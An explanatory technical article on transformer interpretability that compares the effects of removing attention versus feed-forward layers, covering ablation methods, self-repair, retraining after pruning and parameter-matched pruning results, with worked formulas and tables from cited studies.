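# What removing attention layers shows about where transformers store information

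## Attention, feed-forward layers and the question of storage

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly every current large language model. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Its weights, or parameters, hold what it has learned. These are billions of numbers, arranged in matrices, that training adjusts little by little to make the correct next token more probable. If a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" when nothing in the prompt mentions Paris, the link between France and Paris must come from somewhere in those matrices.

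Most of the matrices belong to two kinds of layer. An attention layer lets one position in the text take in information from earlier positions. A feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP, transforms each position separately. One attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer makes a block, and a large model stacks dozens of blocks. To find out what each kind of layer stores, researchers often disable part of the model and see what it can no longer do. Switching off a part to study the effect is called ablation, while removing it permanently, usually to make the model smaller and cheaper, is called pruning.

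Cutting parameters from a transformer's attention layers can do far more damage than cutting the same number from its feed-forward layers. Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming*, cut about 1.5 billion parameters from Qwen3-14B, a model with 40 blocks, and tested it on competition mathematics and hard science questions. Average accuracy was 58.8% when the cut came from the feed-forward layers and 0.7% when a cut of the same size came from the attention layers. To tell whether the attention layers held something vital that the feed-forward layers did not, we need to know what each kind of layer does.

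### One sentence through a block

Suppose the model splits the example into five tokens: "The", "capital", "of", "France", "is". A table of embeddings turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in the largest. Each position then has one running vector, which every layer reads and adds its result to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It does no computing of its own, and whatever a layer writes there stays until another layer removes it. After the last block, another matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

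Before the first layer, the vector at "is" contains no information about France. Elhage and colleagues worked out that a transformer with no layers can learn only which words tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". This doesn't help after "is", because almost any word can follow it. For the model to predict "Paris", the attention layers have to carry information from "France" and "capital" to the last position.

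Each attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, one head adds this to the stream at position *i*:

$$\text{head}(i)=\sum_{j\le i} a_{i,j}\,x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{i,j}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

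Here $x_i$ is the residual stream vector at the receiving position, and $x_j$ is the vector at a position it reads from. The condition $j\le i$ lets each position read only from itself and earlier positions. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices with $d$ rows and $d_h$ columns, where $d_h$ is the width of the head, often 64 or 128. The output matrix $W_O$ has $d_h$ rows and $d$ columns and maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The products $x_iW_Q$, $x_jW_K$ and $x_jW_V$ are called the query, key and value.

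A head at "is" multiplies the query from "is" by the key from each of the five positions and divides each of the resulting scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each scaled score and divides by the total, so the weights $a_{i,j}$ are positive and sum to one. If the scaled scores were 0, 1, 0, 3 and 0 (invented numbers), the weights would be about 0.04, 0.11, 0.04, 0.78 and 0.04. The head would then take 78% of its mixture from the value at "France" and 11% from the value at "capital", multiply the mixture by $W_O$, and add the product to the stream at "is".

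The formula has two halves that can vary independently. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only inside the weights $a_{i,j}$, so they determine which positions the head attends to. The product of $W_V$ and $W_O$, which appear only outside the weights, is the output-value matrix, and it determines what the head outputs once the weights are fixed. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a model built only of attention layers is run once to record its attention weights, then again with those weights frozen. Normalisation aside, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

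Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, prove a similar result for a single layer. They add that, before the output matrix acts, a head can deliver only a weighted average of the values at the positions it reads. They conclude that an attention layer "selects and transports content present in context". This describes the average correctly, but an attention layer can also store information, because its output-value matrix is learned and can turn a vector that stands for "France" into one that stands for "Paris". Elhage and colleagues found a learned association of this kind in a model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers. With "Israel" earlier in the text and "K" as the current token, the layer raised the probability of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

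Each attention layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream. Removing one head therefore deletes one term from the sum and leaves the outputs of the other heads in that layer unchanged, but later layers receive a different input.

Next comes the feed-forward layer, which in its classic form computes

$$\text{FFN}(x)=g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}=\sum_{u=1}^{d_{\text{ff}}} n_u\,w_u$$

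where *x* is the stream vector at one position after the attention layer has written to it. $W_{\text{in}}$ has *d* rows and $d_{\text{ff}}$ columns, $W_{\text{out}}$ has $d_{\text{ff}}$ rows and *d* columns, and *g* is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The layer has $d_{\text{ff}}$ neurons. Neuron *u* compares *x* with its own column of $W_{\text{in}}$, and the result after *g* is its activation $n_u$. The layer then adds up the rows $w_u$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. This pairing of a pattern with a response is why many researchers describe feed-forward layers as key-value memories. The formula contains no sum over positions. At "is", the feed-forward layer can work with "France" only if an attention layer has already brought something of it there.

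Most recent models use a gated variant. Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, give the version in Meta's LLaMA models as

$$\text{FFN}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$$

with *x* now written as a column. $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ both widen the vector, $\odot$ multiplies the two results entry by entry, and $W_{\text{down}}$ brings the product back to width *d*. Swish multiplies a number by its sigmoid, a value between 0 and 1. The layer has three matrices instead of two, and its role in the block is the same.

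Both formulas leave out normalisation. Before a layer reads the stream, modern models rescale the vector to a standard size, often by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. A layer's input therefore depends on the total size of everything earlier layers have written, including parts the layer does not otherwise use.

Feed-forward layers hold most of the parameters. In the classic design, an attention layer has about $4d^2$ parameters across all its heads, and a feed-forward layer with $d_{\text{ff}}=4d$ has $8d^2$, or two thirds of the block's total. Ndubuaku and colleagues give roughly the same fraction for modern models, excluding embeddings. The share is higher, at 80% (62.9 of 78.7 million non-embedding parameters), in the 20-block standard model they trained for comparison, which has gated feed-forward layers and lets pairs of heads share keys and values. Removing a feed-forward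 layer therefore removes many more parameters than removing an attention layer, so a comparison by layers can give a different result from a comparison by parameters.

### Loss and perplexity

The usual measure of damage starts from the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, in units called nats. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 nats; at 0.01 it is 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a test text of *N* tokens:

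$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(\text{token}_t\mid\text{earlier tokens})\right)$$

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, measured a loss of 2.03 nats for Qwen3.5-0.8B on WikiText-2, a test set drawn from Wikipedia. This corresponds to a perplexity of $e^{2.03}\approx 7.6$, where lower is better. The model's predictions are on average about as uncertain as a choice among 7.6 equally likely tokens.

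Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a difference in loss becomes a ratio of perplexities. Six of the Qwen model's 24 blocks use ordinary attention, and the other 18 use linear attention, which needs less computation. When Borobia and colleagues switched off the six, the loss rose by 4.41 nats to 6.44, and the perplexity rose to 625, about 82 times its old value. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) use the same relation to choose which heads to prune in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*. If the perplexity may grow by a factor of at most *r*, the loss may grow by at most $\ln r$.

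Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it also magnifies large effects. Switching off the 18 linear-attention blocks gave a loss of 12.50, just under double the 6.44, and a perplexity of 268,337, which is 429 times the 625. Neither figure measures the effect of removing attention alone, because the method skips the whole block, including its feed-forward layer.

Another difficulty is that perplexity averages over every token, and few tokens in ordinary text depend on a particular fact. Ndubuaku and colleagues compared attention-only models with standard models of equal size. At one stage of the comparison, the attention-only model's deficit per token was five times its overall average on the tokens with the least context to draw on, where the model can rely only on its weights. Those tokens made up only 8% of the total loss. Removing layers could therefore destroy much of a model's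 factual recall and barely change perplexity, while a removal that slightly disturbs every token would change it a lot.

### What a costly part might be doing

Since 2021, when Mor Geva and colleagues described feed-forward layers as key-value memories, the common view has been that transformers store facts in these layers. According to Ikeda and colleagues, most studies conclude that attention mainly mixes information from the tokens and that feed-forward layers mainly store knowledge from training. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes the same roles, with attention layers propagating and retrieving what the feed-forward layers store.

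*The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, sets the common view beside a rival hypothesis that attention matters more for storing knowledge. Much of the work it lists for the rival hypothesis involves steering attention heads. In one study, researchers found a small set of heads linked to factual knowledge in the model Alpaca, shifted their activations while the model ran, and got markedly more truthful answers. Those heads therefore carry something relevant to truth at that moment, but steering them does not show which weights supplied it. Ndubuaku and colleagues take a middle position that seems sensible. They hold that attention weights store associations too, and that storage in feed-forward layers is a tendency rather than a rule.

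If removing attention layers greatly harms a model's performance, that looks like evidence that attention holds specific information. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They fed models prompts that gave a subject and a relation and left out the object, and added noise to the subject's embedding so that recall failed. Then they restored the clean output of one layer at a time and measured how far the right answer recovered. Early feed-forward layers helped most in GPT-2-XL and a small LLaMA model, but early attention layers helped most in a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. They took this to suggest that the Qwen and DeepSeek models store facts in early attention layers.

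In a follow-up, Choe and colleagues severed the same attention layers by putting the noisy output back, but this hardly reduced the recovery. They attributed this to the severing method failing to suppress attention, and instead zeroed the outputs of five consecutive attention layers at the last token of the subject's name. That test again pointed to early attention. But many names span several tokens, and early attention joins them. If the model can no longer connect "Tower" to "Eiffel", it will fail to recall facts about the Eiffel Tower wherever those facts are stored.

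If removing part of a transformer lowers its performance, that part might be storing content. In that case, its weights contain associations such as the one between "Israel" and "Knesset", and removing the part removes those associations.

The head might instead be moving content stored elsewhere. In the running example, a feed-forward layer at "France" might already have written something like "Paris" into the stream there, and the head might then move it to "is". Or the head might move only "France", and a feed-forward layer at "is" might supply the capital. In both cases, removing the head makes the answer fail even though the fact is still intact in the feed-forward weights. Plain copying is also common. Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads in one of their small models copied to a significant degree.

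The remaining possibility, which has little to do with content of any kind, is that removing a part does damage because the part keeps later layers' inputs close to the size and make-up those layers learned to work on. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes an example from a model whose weights the researchers had split into small subcomponents, where they traced how the model predicted the character ">". In one attention layer, removing all but one of the traced output subcomponents lowered the probability only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining one, which acts as a kind of constant bias, essentially destroyed performance, probably because it sets the typical size of activations for much of what follows. In the attention layer just before, keeping only the equivalent subcomponent was not enough, and in an adversarial version of the test the probability fell below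 0.001. Removing either of two neighbouring attention layers can therefore do severe damage, for quite different reasons.

When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro pruned 396 of the 1,024 attention heads in Pythia-2.8B, the remaining heads spread their attention much more widely on text the model had memorised. The average entropy per head, which measures this spread, rose from about 2.08 to 3.65, roughly the difference between attending evenly to 8 positions and to 38. The researchers suspect that removing the heads changed the input to later layers, but they did not test this.

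How much removing a part hurts performance also depends on what else is in the model. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one alone hurts performance little, but removing both hurts it a lot. A small drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that a head does nothing, just as a large drop is weak evidence that it stores something.

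Still, removing a head should cause different damage depending on which of the three roles it plays. If the head stores the link between France and Paris, removing it should hurt that answer and leave unrelated text mostly unaffected. If it moves content, the model should also fail when the answer is in the prompt and only needs to be copied. If it mainly keeps the inputs to later layers at about the right size, replacing its output with its average over many texts should repair most of the damage, even though that average carries no information about the current text.

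## How the way of removing a part changes the measured cost

Each layer takes as input the sum of earlier layers' outputs, so a researcher who removes a part must choose what to add to that sum in its place. The simplest choice is a vector of zeros. For a whole attention layer, this is the same as skipping it, because the layer only adds to the residual stream. The stream then passes unchanged into the feed-forward layer, as *GatePrune* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) describes.

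Zeroing a part also removes the portion of its output that stays the same across texts. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is the harsher method. Zeroing a part that is irrelevant to a task can give later parts that do matter inputs unlike their usual ones. Mean ablation avoids some of this by replacing the part's output with its average over many texts, which keeps the constant portion and removes only the response to the current text.

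The average can still be a value that the part rarely produces. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) looked at attention neurons, the individual numbers in a head's mixture of values before the output matrix is applied. A few of these neurons have activations that cluster around two values, with the average in between. They therefore proposed peak ablation, which sets each neuron to its most common value. Resample ablation instead uses the part's output on another input. The part really does produce this output, but it carries information about the wrong text.

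Pochinkov and colleagues compared these methods on older models. In Mistral 7B, they picked attention neurons at random, replaced them using each method, and measured the loss on 100,000 tokens of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The intact model had a loss of 1.89 nats, or a perplexity of 6.6.

| Replacement | Loss, 50% of neurons | Perplexity | Loss, 90% of neurons | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
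| Most common value | 2.35 | 10.5 | 6.45 | 633 |
| Mean | 2.43 | 11.4 | 6.87 | 963 |
| Zero | 2.49 | 12.1 | 6.75 | 854 |
| Resampled, random characters | 4.52 | 92 | 12.71 | 331,000 |
| Resampled, random tokens | 4.71 | 111 | 7.25 | 1,410 |
| Resampled, generated text | 5.88 | 358 | 10.80 | 49,000 |

The methods in all six rows remove the same share of neurons and the same kind of information about the current text. With 50% of neurons removed, replacing their values with the most common value raises the loss by 0.46 nats, while using values from generated text raises it by 3.99, so close to nine tenths of the larger rise must come from the replacement values. Resampling from ordinary text would probably raise the loss less than using generated text does. The ranking also depends on the model. In an image model, the three constants did about equally well, and in RoBERTa, which fills in masked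 words, resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss with 90% of neurons removed.

Li and Janson (2024) name the two sources of damage in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion is the loss of the information the part had computed about the current text. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which can make the model treat the text as a different one or put later layers in a state that never arose in training. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. A constant carries no information about the current text, so if another replacement that also carries none does more damage, the extra damage is spoofing.

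The test used GPT-2 small, a 12-block OpenAI model from 2019, and sentences that name two people and then have one give something to the other. If Mary and John go to a store and John hands someone a drink, the next name should be "Mary". For the median head or feed-forward layer, replacing the output with the best constant had 11.1% of the measured cost of zeroing it, 17.7% of the cost of resampling it and 33.0% of the cost of using its mean. On this task, about nine tenths of the typical cost of zeroing came from spoofing. The sentences follow a few fixed patterns, so this share could well differ on ordinary text.

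Replacing a part with its mean output sometimes does more damage than skipping it. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found that skipping the last feed-forward layer of Mistral 7B raised perplexity by 3.05, while replacing its output with the stored average raised it by 4.51. Salfati concludes that the layer's value lies in how its output varies from token to token. That explains why the average doesn't help, but not why it does more damage than skipping the layer, since both discard this variation. Perhaps the constant, without the varying output that normally goes with it, pushes the prediction towards the same few words at every position. So even if the model still does worse with the mean in place, that doesn't prove the part held content.

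The damage also depends on the size of the removed part's output. Saikumar and Varghese compared the size of each attention layer's output with that of the residual stream it is added to. The output is larger than the stream in early layers but negligible by comparison in late ones, so skipping an early layer changes the next layer's input far more. When they dropped ten attention layers from Vicuna-7B, perplexity was 10.02 if they chose the layers by a measure of how selectively each can attend, and 355.87 if they chose at random.

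Errors also build up from block to block. Salfati replaced blocks of Mistral 7B with linear maps fitted to imitate them. Replacing only the last block raised perplexity by 1.71. Replacing five blocks raised it by 151, many times the total of five such increases, partly because each replacement changed the inputs to later blocks and made those blocks harder to imitate.

### The most that missing knowledge can cost

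How high could perplexity go if a removal destroyed knowledge and did nothing else? Suppose that a model loses all information about the context but stays calibrated, so that tokens it gives a probability of 10% turn up 10% of the time. The best it can do is give every token its overall frequency in the text. With *V* tokens in the vocabulary and frequencies $p_k$, its loss is

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{V}p_k\ln p_k\;\le\;\ln V$$

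and its perplexity is at most *V*. The two sides are equal only if all tokens are equally common. In real text a few tokens are very common and most are rare, so the frequency model's perplexity is well below *V*. Even a model without the frequencies, which gives every token the same probability, has a perplexity of exactly *V*.

For a vocabulary of four words with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, predicting those frequencies gives a loss of 1.21 nats and a perplexity of 3.4. Giving each word equal probability raises the perplexity to 4. To do worse than that, a model has to be confident and wrong. If it gives one word a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and the favoured word is right a quarter of the time, the loss is 0.25 × 0.03 + 0.75 × 4.61 = 3.46 nats and the perplexity is 32, eight times the vocabulary size.

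Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly among them would give a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.37 nats. Two of the results from Pochinkov and colleagues are above this. With 90% of the attention neurons set to values from random characters, the loss was 12.71 nats, which means that the correct token typically received about a tenth of the probability that uniform guessing would have given it. Losing information can't by itself make a model do worse than uniform guessing. The later layers were still computing, but on inputs they could not use, and the model's output strongly favoured wrong tokens.

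Setting the same share of neurons to their most common values gave 6.45 nats. The information those neurons carried about the current text therefore accounts for at most 6.45 − 1.89 = 4.56 nats, and the rest of the 12.71 comes from the removal method disrupting the model. Some models reach perplexities in the millions when researchers prune only their attention, which is even further above any common vocabulary size.

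The argument works in only one direction. A perplexity of 633 could come from missing information, broken computation or both. A model above the ceiling may also have lost knowledge, but its perplexity can't show how much.

### Self-repair

The measured effect of removing a part can also be too small. The best-known example is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between "Mary" and "John". A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out one task, and in 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this one to 26 attention heads. Early heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and S-inhibition heads use that signal to steer later heads away from the repeated name. At the last position, name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while negative name movers make that answer less likely. The circuit also contains backup name movers, which contribute little unless the name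 movers are removed. Researchers measure performance on the task by subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary", where a logit is the model's score for a word before the softmax.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues report that this margin is normally 2.57. Removing the three main name movers lowers it by only 0.28, because the eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads together lowers the margin by 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

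Whole layers behave similarly. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each remaining layer added directly to the logit of the word the intact model preferred. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 added more than before, which they called the Hydra effect.

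Late feed-forward layers also helped compensate for the removal. They normally lower the logit of the most likely word, but lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that word was gone. When a middle attention layer was removed, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout, a training method that switches off parts at random, caused this compensation, but McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout.

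On ordinary text the effect is weaker and less regular. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models and found that the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes overshooting. They attribute possibly 30% of it to normalisation alone. A head often writes in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the vector shorter. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If *S* is the size before removal and *S′* the size after, the logit of the correct token changes by

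$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where ΔDE is the change in what the head itself adds to that logit. Suppose the logit was 15, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02 (invented numbers). The first term is then +0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution. The replacement method matters here as well. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zeroing shrank the vector every time, while resampling did so on 91% of them.

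Whether "repair" is even the right word is in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts do nothing new after a removal. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting those neurons, they turned their signal down gradually, from λ = 1 (intact) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each later part supported the correct verdict. The support followed a straight line:

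$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ gives the strength and sign of the later part's link to the signal. It was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 later parts, and negative for 52 of those. These 52 already opposed the signal in the intact model, and they opposed it less as it faded. In the Mary and John circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the line, all with negative slopes. If the only measurements are one before removal and one after, this weaker opposition looks like a repair. In this account, zeroing, averaging and resampling all set the signal to a level that the experimenter hasn't chosen and that differs from prompt to prompt.

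Gong and colleagues, by contrast, describe the backups as dormant parts that start to matter only after the removal. The two accounts differ on the mechanism, but in both, the measured cost understates the removed part's contribution.

How much removal understates a part's contribution also depends on the size of the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that retrieve the right name from six Pythia models trained on the same data. They compared the models at the point where the removed heads had been supplying 0.5 logits of the margin. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network and the final normalisation added back 0.55 logits, so the margin ended slightly higher than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits stayed lost. Heads that push against the right name normally take about 1.1 logits off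 the margin in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest model can regain more when that opposition weakens. A part can therefore look useless in a small model and important in a large one while contributing the same amount in both.

### Retraining after pruning

Brief retraining is a rough test of why removing a part lowered a model's performance. A small adjustment may be enough if the remaining parts are merely receiving inputs of the wrong size or mix, but a model that has lost stored information should need a lot of training to recover it.

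Pruned models often recover quickly when retrained. *PERP* (2023) pruned the smallest weights from OPT-2.7B, which made its performance collapse, and then retrained either the biases (constants added inside each layer) or the normalisation settings. Each brought back most of the lost performance, although the biases are only about 0.03% of the model's 2.7 billion parameters (roughly 800,000) and the normalisation settings about 0.01% (roughly 270,000). These are probably too few to relearn much of what the pruned weights held.

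*Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-7B. Pruning half of the model raised perplexity to 920.6. About two minutes of training with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model, then lowered it to 24.3.

Some of this recovery may be adaptation to the test material. *No Free Swap* (2026) removed blocks from Qwen3-8B, trained the pruned model with LoRA on WikiText-2, and gave the intact model the same training. The intact model's perplexity also improved, from 23.5 to 17.3. After allowing for this, 200 steps of LoRA training had still recovered 60% of the damage from removing one block and 48% from removing three.

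Results after longer retraining are weaker evidence about storage, because the model can relearn what it lost. In *Small LLMs* (2026), one method of halving a model raised perplexity on WikiText-2 to 36,761.5, but after retraining on 50 billion tokens, the model did about as well as models halved in other ways. The researchers attribute the high perplexity to a residual stream left in poor condition, and they call perplexity straight after pruning a poor predictor of the final result. However, the model could also have relearned many facts from the 50 billion tokens.

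Retraining does not always restore all the performance lost when blocks are removed. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed a quarter of the blocks from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tried to restore its ability to write out answers to problems. A gap remained after retraining all the parameters, and also after using ten times as much data. The gap might reflect lost content, or the task might need the extra steps of computation that the missing blocks provided.

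The measured damage also depends on how the model is tested. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored both models on the same exam questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, only removing the earliest layers did much damage. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and late layers also did substantial damage. Perplexity is similar to the first kind of score because it also measures the probability of text the model didn't write.

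### A reversed answer at a lower perplexity

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) tested whether perplexity tracks damage to a known circuit. They pruned GPT-2 small in twelve ways, removing 30, 50 or 70% of either the attention heads or the feed-forward neurons, chosen by magnitude or at random. Magnitude pruning zeroes the heads with the smallest query weights or the neurons with the smallest input weights. They did not retrain the model.

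They measured perplexity on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and tested each model on 300 sentences like the one about Mary and John. They also gave each model sentences saying that something lasted from one year to another, with the second year left incomplete, and checked whether the model completed it with a later year. The intact model had a perplexity of 11.54 and got 94.8% of the names and 94.0% of the years right.

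| Removed | Choice | Share | Perplexity | Names right | Years right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Magnitude | 30% | 23.37 | 51.4% | 66.1% |
| Heads | Random | 30% | 140.10 | 36.4% | 49.9% |
| Neurons | Magnitude | 30% | 74.61 | 17.7% | 0.2% |
| Neurons | Random | 30% | 102.09 | 35.6% | 33.8% |
| Heads | Magnitude | 50% | 41.24 | 45.7% | 53.5% |
| Heads | Random | 50% | 140.65 | 31.0% | 1.0% |
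| Neurons | Magnitude | 50% | 262.28 | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Neurons | Random | 50% | 300.49 | 38.2% | 0.0% |
| Heads | Magnitude | 70% | 83.79 | 47.9% | 17.7% |
| Heads | Random | 70% | 538.39 | 41.6% | 8.2% |
| Neurons | Magnitude | 70% | 18,934 | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| Neurons | Random | 70% | 1,126 | 47.9% | 0.0% |

At 30% removal, the model without the low-magnitude neurons has a lower perplexity than the model without the random heads (74.61 versus 140.10), but it picks the right name only 17.7% of the time, the worst of all twelve results. Its average margin between the names fell from +2.94 to −2.48, compared with −0.71 for the model without the random heads.

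That model still had all 26 heads of the circuit. The name movers, which normally added 3.58 to the margin, now subtracted 1.10. One of them placed 65% of its attention on the repeated name and 5% on the right one. The heads still copied names, but they copied the wrong one because the feed-forward layers no longer supplied the signals that directed them. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this to the loss of the largest neurons, although they describe their method as removing the smallest. This discrepancy does not affect the attention measurements.

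A model that had lost the information would be right about half the time. At 17.7% accuracy, the pruned model still distinguishes the two names quite reliably, since choosing the name it didn't pick would be right 82.3% of the time. The pruning therefore left the information in place and disrupted only how the model used it. Removing half of the heads by magnitude instead zeroed the heads that write the answer, which left accuracy near chance, at 45.7%, with a perplexity of only 41.24.

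When 30% of heads or neurons are removed, which removal raises perplexity more depends on how the parts are chosen. Random removal does more damage to heads (a perplexity of 140.10, against 102.09 for neurons), while removal by magnitude does more damage to neurons (74.61, against 23.37 for heads). At 50%, removing neurons raises perplexity more under both rules. Removing the same percentage of each also doesn't remove the same number of parameters, since 30% of GPT-2's neurons hold about twice as many as 30% of its heads.

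The perplexity of 18,934 is below the loosest ceiling of 50,257, which a model would score by guessing uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary. But children's stories use only a small part of that vocabulary, and a model that predicted only from how often each word occurs in them would almost certainly do far better. Much of the increase in perplexity must therefore come from broken computation.

Different parts matter most on the second task. In the intact model, three feed-forward layers make the largest direct contributions to choosing a later year. With 30% of the neurons removed by magnitude, the model got only 0.2% of the years right, compared with 66.1% when 30% of the heads were removed the same way. These results come from one small model, two artificial tasks and a single random seed, so the exact numbers could change. But the reversal on the name task is too large to be explained by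 a few unusual sentences, and it did not show up in perplexity.

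## Removing equal amounts of attention and feed-forward parameters

Qwen3-14B collapsed when it lost about 1.5 billion parameters from its attention layers rather than its feed-forward layers. This is the strongest evidence that losing attention does more damage, but the attention layers are much smaller, so the same number of parameters is a far larger fraction of those layers.

### The same number of parameters

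The residual stream of Qwen3-14B has a width of 5,120. Each attention layer has 40 query heads that share 8 sets of keys and values, all of width 128. Its query and output matrices have 26.2 million parameters each, and its key and value matrices have 5.2 million each, for a total of 62.9 million. Each feed-forward layer has three matrices of 5,120 by 17,408, for a total of 267.4 million parameters. The model's 40 blocks together have 2.52 billion attention parameters and 10.70 billion feed-forward parameters.

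Lim and colleagues removed 1.494 billion parameters from either the attention layers (59% of their parameters) or the feed-forward layers (14%). They also made several other cuts of about the same size. They narrowed attention layers by removing some of the dimensions inside every head, and feed-forward layers by removing some of the neurons. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on a 2025 mathematics competition and on graduate-level science questions.

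| Cut | Attention lost | Feed-forward lost | Mathematics | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 72.2 | 62.3 | 67.3 |
| All feed-forward layers narrowed | 0% | 14% | 62.2 | 55.4 | 58.8 |
| All layers of both kinds narrowed | 15% | 10% | 43.3 | 53.2 | 48.3 |
| 6 feed-forward layers removed | 0% | 15% | 0.0 | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| All attention layers narrowed | 59% | 0% | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
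| 24 attention layers removed | 60% | 0% | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

When a quarter of the cut came from attention, the two parts lost similar fractions (15% and 10%). The model did 19 points worse in mathematics than when the whole cut came from the feed-forward layers, but only about 2 points worse in science, which is within the variation between runs. Removing attention still did more harm here, at least for long mathematical solutions, but the difference is much smaller than the one between 58.8 and 0.7.

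The location of the removed feed-forward parameters mattered almost as much as whether the removed parameters were feed-forward or attention. Removing six whole feed-forward layers left an average of 8.8%, while removing slightly fewer feed-forward parameters from across all 40 layers left 58.8%. This 50-point gap would be hard to explain if the damage from removing parameters measured how much they stored.

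The science score of 1.3% is also too low to measure lost knowledge, because guessing among the four possible answers to each question would score about 25%. The model with narrowed attention layers must usually have failed to write a usable answer. Lim and colleagues show similar failures in models pruned by other methods, including one that repeated the word "letter" until it reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens.

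Removing 59% of the attention parameters is also certain to change which tokens the heads attend to. The value and output matrices hold exactly half of the attention parameters in Qwen3-14B, so some of the cut must have come from the query and key matrices. Narrowing those matrices can make the model fail even if every association in the output-value matrices is intact.

Comparisons on Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, have the same imbalance. Its attention layers hold about a third of the parameters in each block. *MultiPruner* (Muñoz, Yuan and Jain, 2025) tested several ways of removing 22% of the whole model. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 5.47 to 9.41 when the 22% came from feed-forward neurons alone, and to 142.2 when it came from attention heads alone. That 22% is about a third of the feed-forward parameters but more than two thirds of the attention parameters.

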